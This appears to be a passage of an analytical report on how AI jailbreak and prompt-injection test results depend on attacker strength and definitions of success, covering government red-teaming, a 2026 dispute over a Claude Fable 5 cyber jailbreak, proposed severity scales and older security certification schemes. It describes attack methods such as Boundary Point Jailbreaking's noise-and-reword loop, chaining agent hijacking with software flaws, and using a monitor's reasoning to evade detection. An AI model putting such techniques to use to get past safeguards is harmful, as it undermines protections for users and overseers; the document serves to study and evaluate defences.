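| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Opus 4.8 was the easiest of the three models to hijack without safeguards but the hardest with the safeguards in use at the time. A buyer who relied on the results without safeguards would have picked the wrong model for a finished product, but someone planning to use the model without these safeguards would need those results.

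The updated safeguards nearly eliminate the differences, but Anthropic developed them in response to these results and doesn't report any new attacks written to defeat them. The zeros show that Anthropic fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but a red-teamer who studied the new safeguards might find others.

Access to a model's weights changes the result more. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

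### What government testers get

Government testers sometimes have access that no customer has. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed
- its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse
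- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- test configurations with some protections and account bans switched off

Seeing the monitor's reasoning, switching off a layer of the defense, and being exempt from bans can each save an attacker time. The reasoning may reveal which phrase gave an attack away, so the tester can change only that phrase. With one layer switched off, the tester can look for weaknesses in another. Without bans, the tester can keep using the same account after repeatedly setting off alarms.

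OpenAI says that real attackers wouldn't have these resources. It also says that by the end of the project, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. Government testers may therefore need far fewer hours than a criminal would, though OpenAI doesn't report how long the same search would take without the special access.

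An attacker may need much less access to use a jailbreak than to discover it. Once someone has found wording that works, an ordinary customer can copy it without repeating the failed attempts that would have triggered a ban. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts. Testing with special access therefore overstates how quickly an outsider would find a weakness, but the weakness may still be real.

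CAISI's testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand how the system worked, but they later attacked the released product. They found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an agent-hijacking attack, which worked about half the time. The combination could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

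The product would have passed a test of the two vulnerabilities alone. It failed because CAISI's testers combined methods from two fields. A realistic threat model based on past attacks might have left out that combination.

Some outside testers have less access than paying customers. In the bug bounty for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, participants couldn't use the programming interface (API), which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after the safeguards blocked them, although Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back in this way. If testers find no jailbreaks under those restrictions, that is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than one would expect from the number of participants.

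### What testers found in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 also shows how much results depend on the definition of success. Its main cyber safeguard has two stages. A small detector reads Fable 5's internal activity and passes suspicious conversations to another AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request. A jailbreak has to keep both stages from blocking the request and also get Fable 5 to help.

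Anthropic distinguishes a task-specific jailbreak, which lets the model complete one cyber task, from a universal one, which unblocks most or all such tasks. Neither term covers a single harmful answer, which is the easiest success to achieve. The table shows what several testers tried and found. Results with an asterisk are for Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
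|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks | One harmful answer | None |
| AISI | A few hours | Answers to single harmful questions | Yes |
| AISI | About two more days | Reliable completion of long tasks | No, though some attacks got through several steps |
| Public bug bounty* | About 100,000 attempts | One completed task | Two jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
| Public bug bounty* | The same attempts | A universal jailbreak | None |
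| Trajectory Labs* | Five days adapting an earlier attack | A working exploit for the Firefox browser | Yes |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Short cyber tasks | 5% completed |

The first two rows are the clearest comparison of a weak attacker with a strong one. Both testers had access to the final launch version of the safeguards and tried to get answers to single questions. None of the public jailbreaks worked, while AISI's experts succeeded within hours.

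In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued three days after the system card, Anthropic claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It defined this as a jailbreak that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities." AISI's jailbreak got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. When the testers extended the jailbreak to longer tasks, the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole task. Both accounts can be true, because AISI broke the safeguards without meeting Anthropic's definition.

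A different definition of a universal jailbreak could have changed the verdict. FAR.AI's threshold is useful answers to 75% of a domain's harmful requests, and it doesn't require the model to carry out a long task. AISI's jailbreak might have met that standard, but AISI didn't report what share of questions the jailbreak worked on.

Anthropic also wrote that it hadn't received any disclosure of a concerning, narrower jailbreak "that led to a harmful result." This is harder to reconcile with AISI's finding of malicious multi-step actions. The two are consistent only if a harmful result means something worse than an answer or action the safeguards should have blocked. The company added that the disclosed jailbreaks gave either harmless responses or no uplift specific to the Mythos models, so it seems to have been judging success by uplift. Under that criterion, an attacker can defeat the safeguards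 and still not count as successful.

Anthropic applied a similar test to a researcher's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Outsiders can't always check the company's claim, but it is a reason to be cautious about screenshots of harmful answers.

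Anthropic had said in the system card that it expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by leading experts. They survived only a few hours if one harmful answer counts as a failure, but were still holding after more than two days, when AISI gave its interim findings, if the attacker must reliably complete a long task. AISI was still improving its attack when Fable 5 launched.

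### GPT-5.5 and the problem with comparing hours

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Whether Fable 5 looks more resistant than GPT-5.5 depends on which jailbreaks count. Fable 5 was first jailbroken in "a few hours", so it looks no better if any jailbreak counts, but no universal jailbreak had been found for it after more than two days.

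The second comparison is fairer because it uses a similar criterion for both models, but it doesn't show how much stronger Fable 5's safeguards were. AISI warned that the time it spent on Fable 5 didn't measure relative robustness, since it had to adapt its methods to long tasks and had little time. CNAS doesn't specify which GPT-5.5 tasks the jailbreak unlocked or what access the testers had.

Hours of red-teaming also mean little unless we know who the attackers were. CNAS notes that in tests reported in January, an Anthropic defense withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming with no universal jailbreak. The next month, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that makes attacks on closed systems easier. The attacker starts with harmful prompts that the system always blocks and adds random noise to the text until some versions get through. The attacker then rewords the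 attack to raise the share that gets through, removes some of the noise and repeats until the system accepts the prompts without noise.

This gives an attacker a sense of progress even when the system reveals only whether it blocked a request, so an hour of work with the technique may achieve more than many hours without it. But Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply it to safeguards like Fable 5's and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some single answers and made limited progress on longer tasks.

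CNAS suggests judging jailbreaks by how many requests they work on, how long a task they can sustain, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could reproduce them. By these criteria, AISI's early result on Fable 5 covered several kinds of question but only shallow tasks. CNAS's summary says AISI extended the jailbreak to "multiturn agentic workflows within days," but leaves out that it did not reliably complete long tasks, which matters a good deal to its severity.

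Anthropic has since moved towards grading jailbreaks too. When it restored access to Fable 5, it published a list of the harms its cyber classifiers do and don't aim to prevent, along with a draft severity scale. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with ratings based on the capability gained, its breadth, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon and how easily others could discover it.

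Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the later Fable 5.1. This standard may be more useful than universality, but the two statements don't show that Fable 5.1 was harder to break than Fable 5.

### Which changes reverse a verdict

Giving the attacker more attempts, more knowledge or a better attack method can turn a pass into a fail but not, apart from chance, the reverse, because a stronger attacker can always do what the weaker one did. A stricter definition of a successful attack has the opposite effect, since it can turn a fail into a pass. The worst-case school is therefore right that a pass against a weak attacker is little evidence of how a defense would hold up against a strong one. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025 and Fable 5 in 2026 both support this.

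Rankings often stay the same when the number of attempts changes. In Anthropic's coding and browser tests without added safeguards, four models with extended thinking ranked in the same order by successful attempts as by broken scenarios. In the computer-use test, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places. Attacks worked in 7.14% of attempts on Opus and 12.0% on Sonnet, but Opus broke in 7 of 14 scenarios and Sonnet in 6, a difference too small to mean much. Adding safeguards to the browser test changed the ranking far more.

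CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives further reason to take large differences in attack success seriously. In the competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, so a rule that one success means failure would reject them all. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, while attacks transferred less well in the other direction.

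A realist can therefore use a fairly weak test to compare finished products if the differences are large and each product faces the same attacks under the same definition of success. This doesn't work when the test is so weak that every product scores zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may be such a case. PromptArmor, a security company, says its benchmark *FrontierBreach* is the only known one with any successful attacks on that model. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but one verified success would show that zeros on the other benchmarks don't mean the model is immune.

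## The 2026 dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was off the market for almost three weeks because of a disagreement about what counts as a broken safeguard. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's cyber safeguards. The US government treated their finding as a national security threat, while Anthropic considered it a minor bypass that gave attackers nothing new. The two sides had no agreed definition of failure, and no outside body was responsible for deciding whether the safeguards had failed.

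### From release to recall in three days

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| June 11 | Amazon gives its report to administration officials in the evening |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
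| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first few days. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that officials hadn't objected. After the launch, at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials about the model. Amazon's part was puzzling because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks.

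Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't explain the threat. Fortune (2026) reported on June 18 that after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump approved the decision to cut off access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

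The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export." Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off that night. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

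The directive sorted users by nationality, which was an odd response to a jailbreak. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a security engineer in an allied country. The rule makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign states, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

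### What the Amazon researchers got from the model

In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

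Anthropic checked whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried the exploit on eight models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass hadn't exposed any ability unique to a model of Mythos's level.

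These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. Researchers who point a model at simple code will find simple flaws, and the same prompts might have found much worse ones in a harder codebase, where only a model of Mythos's level could succeed. Anthropic doesn't describe testing the prompts on harder code.

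The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with the list of permitted and forbidden uses that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned. The list sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the safeguards to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
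| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying how malware works | Allow, with some false alarms |

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report belong in the low-risk category, since other models could find them. Writing an exploit looks more like high-risk use, and the list makes no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Anthropic called the whole finding a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. That description fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit, although code that demonstrates one flaw is very different from ransomware.

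### The safety margin in the classifiers

Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor depends on how it sets its classifiers. It deliberately makes them block some requests it believes are harmless. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A hypothetical example shows how a margin can limit a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and harmful ones score 70 or more. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers every score by 15 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 up, harmful requests that originally scored 70 to 84 now get through. If it blocks everything from 50 up, the disguise lets through only harmless requests that originally scored 50 to 64, because the lowest-scoring harmful requests drop only to 55.

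The margin in this example is 20 points wide, so a disguise that lowers scores by 25 points would get the mildest harmful requests past it. Real disguises also lower some scores more than others. The margin also burdens everyone who sends an ordinary request that scores between 50 and 69.

A wide margin complicates jailbreak reporting. To a user, a request that the classifier blocks as a precaution looks the same as one it blocks because Anthropic thinks it dangerous. Someone who gets past the block has defeated the safeguard from their point of view, but only Anthropic knows which kind of request it was. The company published its detailed list of categories in July, too late to help Amazon's researchers judge what they had found. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic placed every jailbreak reported so far inside the margin or in the ambiguous area just beyond it.

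### The government's unwritten standard

Officials have never published the standard they applied, so outsiders have to infer it from what they said and did. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said officials feared that users could enter prompts that got around safeguards against cyberattacks, bioweapons and other dangers. If that was the test, any bypass counted as a failure, whatever the model then produced. According to CNAS, the administration also told the public that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner." This is a reason to believe the bypass worked, but it doesn't establish how much damage the bypass could do.

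Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. The evidence supports this if the rule covers every model. By late 2025, AISI's testers had broken every model they had tried, and Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune.

But an administration official described a narrower rule to Axios. In the official's view, other models weren't national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. Developers of any model at or above that bar would have to go through the administration, which would make sure the government's own security apparatus was hardened enough. In June this rule would have stopped only Anthropic's two models. Other companies would have faced it as they caught up, and better safeguards alone wouldn't have been enough, because release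 would also depend on how well the government could defend itself.

Another source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's reaction. The source told Axios that "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. By this account, Anthropic failed by responding too slowly rather than by having weak safeguards.

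The outcome fits this last explanation best. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique, even though the company repeated on the same day that it expected people to find more jailbreaks. If officials had insisted on safeguards that nobody could get around, they would have had to keep the controls in place.

The two sides also disagreed about whom the safeguards had to stop. Anthropic assumed an attacker who can already use GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model and wants something better. On this view, a bypass matters only if it supplies what those tools can't. Officials seem to have assumed an attacker who could find any small gap and later widen it to reach the full abilities of a Mythos-level model. With such an attacker, a bypass is alarming even before anyone has done harm with it.

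The officials had some reason for caution. Shutting down a model for a few days while experts check how far a technique extends does much less harm than leaving criminals with access to the best hacking tool, if that is what the technique unlocks. The case for an 18-day ban is weaker, because Anthropic had reproduced the findings with other models by the first evening. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

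### What outside experts and CAISI concluded

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read Amazon's report, unlike most commentators, but Anthropic had chosen to show it to her. She told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the report's contents. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions that defenders normally ask, and she argued that all AI models need to help defenders in this way for defense to keep pace with attacks.

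About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter that Fortune (2026) described on June 15. They included employees of Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos, as well as academic researchers. The letter said Mythos-class models were quite good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks." It said GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and Kimi could review code much as Fable 5 had done for Amazon.

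The letter goes further than Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, Fable 5's safeguards restrict capabilities that attackers can't get elsewhere, and the signatories' argument applies only to the simple work in Amazon's report. The signatories also use these tools in their jobs, so they are well placed to see the harm a ban would do but perhaps less inclined to support one.

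CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could have provided a more independent view. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." Those words are Anthropic's paraphrase and cover both the old and new safeguards, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* presents them as CAISI's description of the new ones.

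If the paraphrase is accurate, experts in the Commerce Department thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. The two judgements can be consistent, because safeguards can be the strongest available and still too weak for a model this capable. Anthropic also says that the US government was among those that attacked the safeguards before launch, which would have given officials a chance to learn how strong they were before Amazon called.

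### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it complained that there was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to decide when to act. It proposed a severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, the programme that gives partners access to Mythos for defensive work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS, the severity score for software flaws.

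The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) draft, which Anthropic published after restoring access, scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. The score falls if many of the results are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
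- Breadth is the number of distinct targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is public gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

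The scores add up to an initial level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If a finding scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the finding gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

After the calculation, the level may go up but not down. Someone might raise it because a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. This rule makes it harder to play down a bad result, but it doesn't prevent a scorer from being too lenient on the individual axes, which require most of the judgement.

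Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used piece of Java software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same output today would have no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a level, because the rule applies within one assessment and the present-day case is a new one.

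Based on the evidence Anthropic published, Amazon's finding would probably also rate CJS-0, the lowest rating on the scale, because eight other models could write the exploit. It would get this rating even though the technique caused an unprecedented use of export controls. Officials who disagreed would have had to show that the technique worked on harder code, which would at least have given the two sides a specific experiment to argue about.

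Anthropic had told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple. That simplicity supports Anthropic's claim that the finding was routine. But simple techniques score higher on the CJS scale for ease of weaponization and discoverability, so if the same few words had given attackers anything valuable, their simplicity would have made the jailbreak worse.

### How the scale's design affects the score

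Developers had good reasons to write the first draft, since they receive most reports of jailbreaks and can reproduce them. But they have an incentive to give low scores, as they do in their bounty programmes, and the draft does not specify who assigns the scores or settles disagreements over them. Amazon, which has reported a serious finding itself, also helped write the draft, but it sells access to Claude and has invested in Anthropic.

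The draft's moving baseline is also reasonable. A jailbreak that gives attackers only what they already have adds little harm, and blocking defenders from doing the same work makes software less safe. Anthropic therefore doesn't try to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that many other models can find.

Like developers' own uplift calculations, the score has the drawback of depending on what rivals have released. If one technique breaks two equally capable models, the first break might be rated critical, but the second could score zero once attackers can freely use the first model.

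It also isn't clear whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5's safeguards held in FAR.AI's July test, while Grok 4.5's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's broke easily. If attackers can already use those models for a cyber task, a later break in Fable 5 would matter less for that task.

Secrecy lowers the score for a similar reason. Criminals can't use a technique that only one honest researcher knows, so a developer with limited staff should first deal with techniques circulating online. Scoring confidential reports lower also encourages developers and researchers to fix a problem before publicising it.

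But keeping a report secret doesn't stop others from finding the technique independently. CNAS writes that officials heard that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5 within days. A spy agency that found a jailbreak would also keep it confidential, so nobody would know to raise the score. The same rule gives developers another reason to put researchers under confidentiality agreements.

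The scale covers only cyberattacks. Rating the bioweapons risks that reportedly worry officials would require a separate scale with a different definition of capability gain, because testing a partly correct answer about a pathogen is slower and more expensive than testing exploit code.

### CNAS's proposal for a public process

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA judge jailbreaks along four axes. These axes resemble Anthropic's, even though the two proposals give the decision to different people.

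| Question | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work for one answer, a conversation or a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How hard is it to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people can obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

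Depth is a useful addition because it separates a jailbreak like AISI's early one for Fable 5 from one that lets the model reliably complete long tasks. CNAS also treats capabilities that are already available as less serious, so its ratings would shift as other models improved. But CNAS doesn't add up the four ratings or let one cancel the others, which gives officials more room for judgement and makes their decisions harder to predict.

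The process matters more than the axes. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported attack, try variations and run it against models from across the industry. This would address the main gap in the published evidence about Amazon's finding, because testers could try the technique on harder code and independently check what other models can do. The two agencies would also decide when the public could learn about a jailbreak, and meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

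CNAS wants the response to match the risk. Options range from fixing one jailbreak, to limiting access to people with verified identities, to ending all public access. The government could also strengthen the systems attackers are likely to target. In June, the government moved to the severe end of this range within a day, partly because Anthropic couldn't verify who its users were.

CNAS's proposal would have given officials better evidence in June, but it doesn't set the level of risk that would justify each step, so reasonable officials could still have drawn opposite conclusions. The NSA's interest in hacking tools for its own operations is also a reason to have someone else check its ratings.

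### What the settlement changed

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 26 that the negotiations had made "significant progress." When the controls ended, he posted that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He used the word "approve" even though an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any mandatory approval.

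*Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (Tom's Hardware) describes the technical change as a single filter tuned to block one technique. Anthropic says this new classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time and that the rare leaks aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. That rate applies to a static attack, not to an attacker who rewords the prompts.

The filter causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits the increase but gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can weigh the false alarms against the filter's benefit. The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes them less disruptive, but it also makes the benefit look smaller, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit.

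Anthropic's promises to the government may matter more in the long run. It will give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and provide staff to help test both. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the fixes so they can test them independently. It also set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, which is far more severe than the laboratory demonstration that alarmed officials in June.

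The settlement did not resolve the original disagreement. The two sides published no joint finding on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, and in August Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called it "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak." Officials didn't publicly accept Anthropic's uplift test or commit to using a severity score before the next recall.

No government or rival developer appears to have adopted the CJS scale by early December 2026. The closest it has come to wider acceptance is a jailbreak rating that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November, whose criteria, as Ferreira lists them, closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, so the proposal extends the idea to more of the industry without giving anyone outside it control over the ratings.

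## What older certification schemes show about who sets the attacker

Certifiers of operating systems, payment terminals and smart cards were scoring attacks long before Anthropic drafted its jailbreak scale. In their schemes, the vendor usually pays for the test and has a say in how strong an attacker it assumes, so their history gives some evidence on whether this arrangement leads tests to assume too weak an attacker.

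### How Common Criteria sets the attacker

Common Criteria, the international system that the EU's first certification scheme uses for its attack scores, divides the work among several parties. The vendor writes a security target, which lists what the product protects and against which threats. A government or a group of users may write a protection profile, a set of requirements for a whole type of product, which the vendor can adopt. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

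Under the evaluation method of Common Criteria (2022), also published as ISO/IEC 18045, whoever writes the security target or protection profile, not the laboratory, rates the expected attackers as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. The laboratory doesn't have to look for attacks beyond that rating. If a tester working at the Moderate level happens to find a flaw that only a High attacker could exploit, the report lists it as a residual vulnerability and the product can still pass.

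A profile could take this choice away from the vendor. But Jarvis (2004) writes in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that profiles were optional and hadn't caught on as their designers probably expected. Vendors can also write profiles themselves. Diebold, NCR and Siemens Nixdorf all made cash machines and helped write a 1999 profile for them. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) complain in *Thinking inside the box* that this profile contained no security policy and missed many problems that were well known at the time.

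### One attack scored twice

To decide whether an attacker of a given rating could carry out an attack, the laboratory scores how hard the attack is. The general method uses five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Common Criteria says its example point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

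The smart-card industry has its own table, in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). It scores each factor once for finding the attack and again for using written instructions to repeat it on another card. The number of cards the attacker needs replaces the window of opportunity.

Suppose an expert spends more than a month finding a way to extract a key from a card, and another expert can repeat the attack in under a month. Finding the attack requires a design document that counts as "restricted" information because the vendor shares it with other companies under confidentiality agreements.

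| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a month: 6 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | None beyond the instructions: 0 |
| Cards needed | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

The attack scores 29 points. If this is the easiest attack on the card, the bands below put the card's resistance at Moderate.

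| The card resists attackers rated | Points for the easiest attack |
|---|---|
| High | At least 31 |
| Moderate | 25 to 30 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21 to 24 |
| Basic | 16 to 20 |
| None (the card gets no rating) | 15 or fewer |

If the vendor had kept the design document within a few named teams, it would count as "sensitive" information, worth 4 points instead of 2. The total would rise to 31 and the card would reach High, although the chip, the attack and the equipment would be the same. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association, still listed these bands in a May presentation.

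Giving points for secrecy conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle. If the sensitive document leaked to the public, the same attack would lose 4 points and the card's rating would fall back to Moderate.

Testers' judgement can also affect the rating when a score is near the boundary. They often estimate how long it would take to repeat an attack instead of repeating it in full. In the first version of the example, changing that estimate from just under a month to just over would add 2 points and also lift the card to High. The developer may challenge the scores before certification. If the developer and the laboratory can't agree, the national certification body decides.

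### The attackers left out of the Windows 2000 certificate

In 2002 Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 at Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4), out of seven levels. METU's *Data Protection and Security* recounts that Microsoft sponsored the evaluation, which used the Controlled Access Protection Profile. The profile assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and it covered accidental or casual attempts to breach security. It excluded determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers, who might be the main worry for a company with servers on the internet.

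Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* drew wide attention to this limit. The US National Security Agency, a public authority, had chosen the weak attacker when it wrote the profile in 1999, and Microsoft chose to have its product tested on those terms. The profile also described its environment as having a "moderate level of risk." Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called the word "moderate" very unfortunate. He thought the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated what its levels achieved because it feared people would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

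The profile required only EAL3, and Microsoft went one level higher, to EAL4. In the same mailing-list discussion, Luman (2002) wrote that most commercial Unix vendors were obtaining EAL4 against this profile, so Microsoft was following its competitors. But the profile still didn't cover determined attackers at the higher level. The higher level meant more confidence in the evaluation, not necessarily a more secure product, as TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) pointed out when more Microsoft products passed evaluation against the same profile.

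The certificate also covered only three editions of Windows 2000, with Service Pack 3 and one additional fix, according to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*. A customer who installed the next security update would be running software that the certificate didn't name.

### PIN terminals and the $25,000 requirement

The assumed attacker was much stronger in the rules for the terminals where shoppers type their PINs. To get Visa's approval, a terminal had to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or inserting a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours or trigger detection.

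Drimer and colleagues examined two of the most widely used terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, bought online for less than $20 each. Visa had approved both, but neither met any of the four conditions. The Ingenico had a compartment at the back for optional cards, and an attacker could push a bent paperclip through a hole inside it to touch the line that carried data between the bank card and the terminal. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. Attaching the tap took minutes with some practice.

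British cards and terminals exchanged the PIN without encryption, so the tap revealed it along with enough card data to make a magnetic-strip copy. According to Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, recording and analysing transactions took a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience in digital design. They repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC in 2008, with the consent of the shop's owner and the journalist whose card they used.

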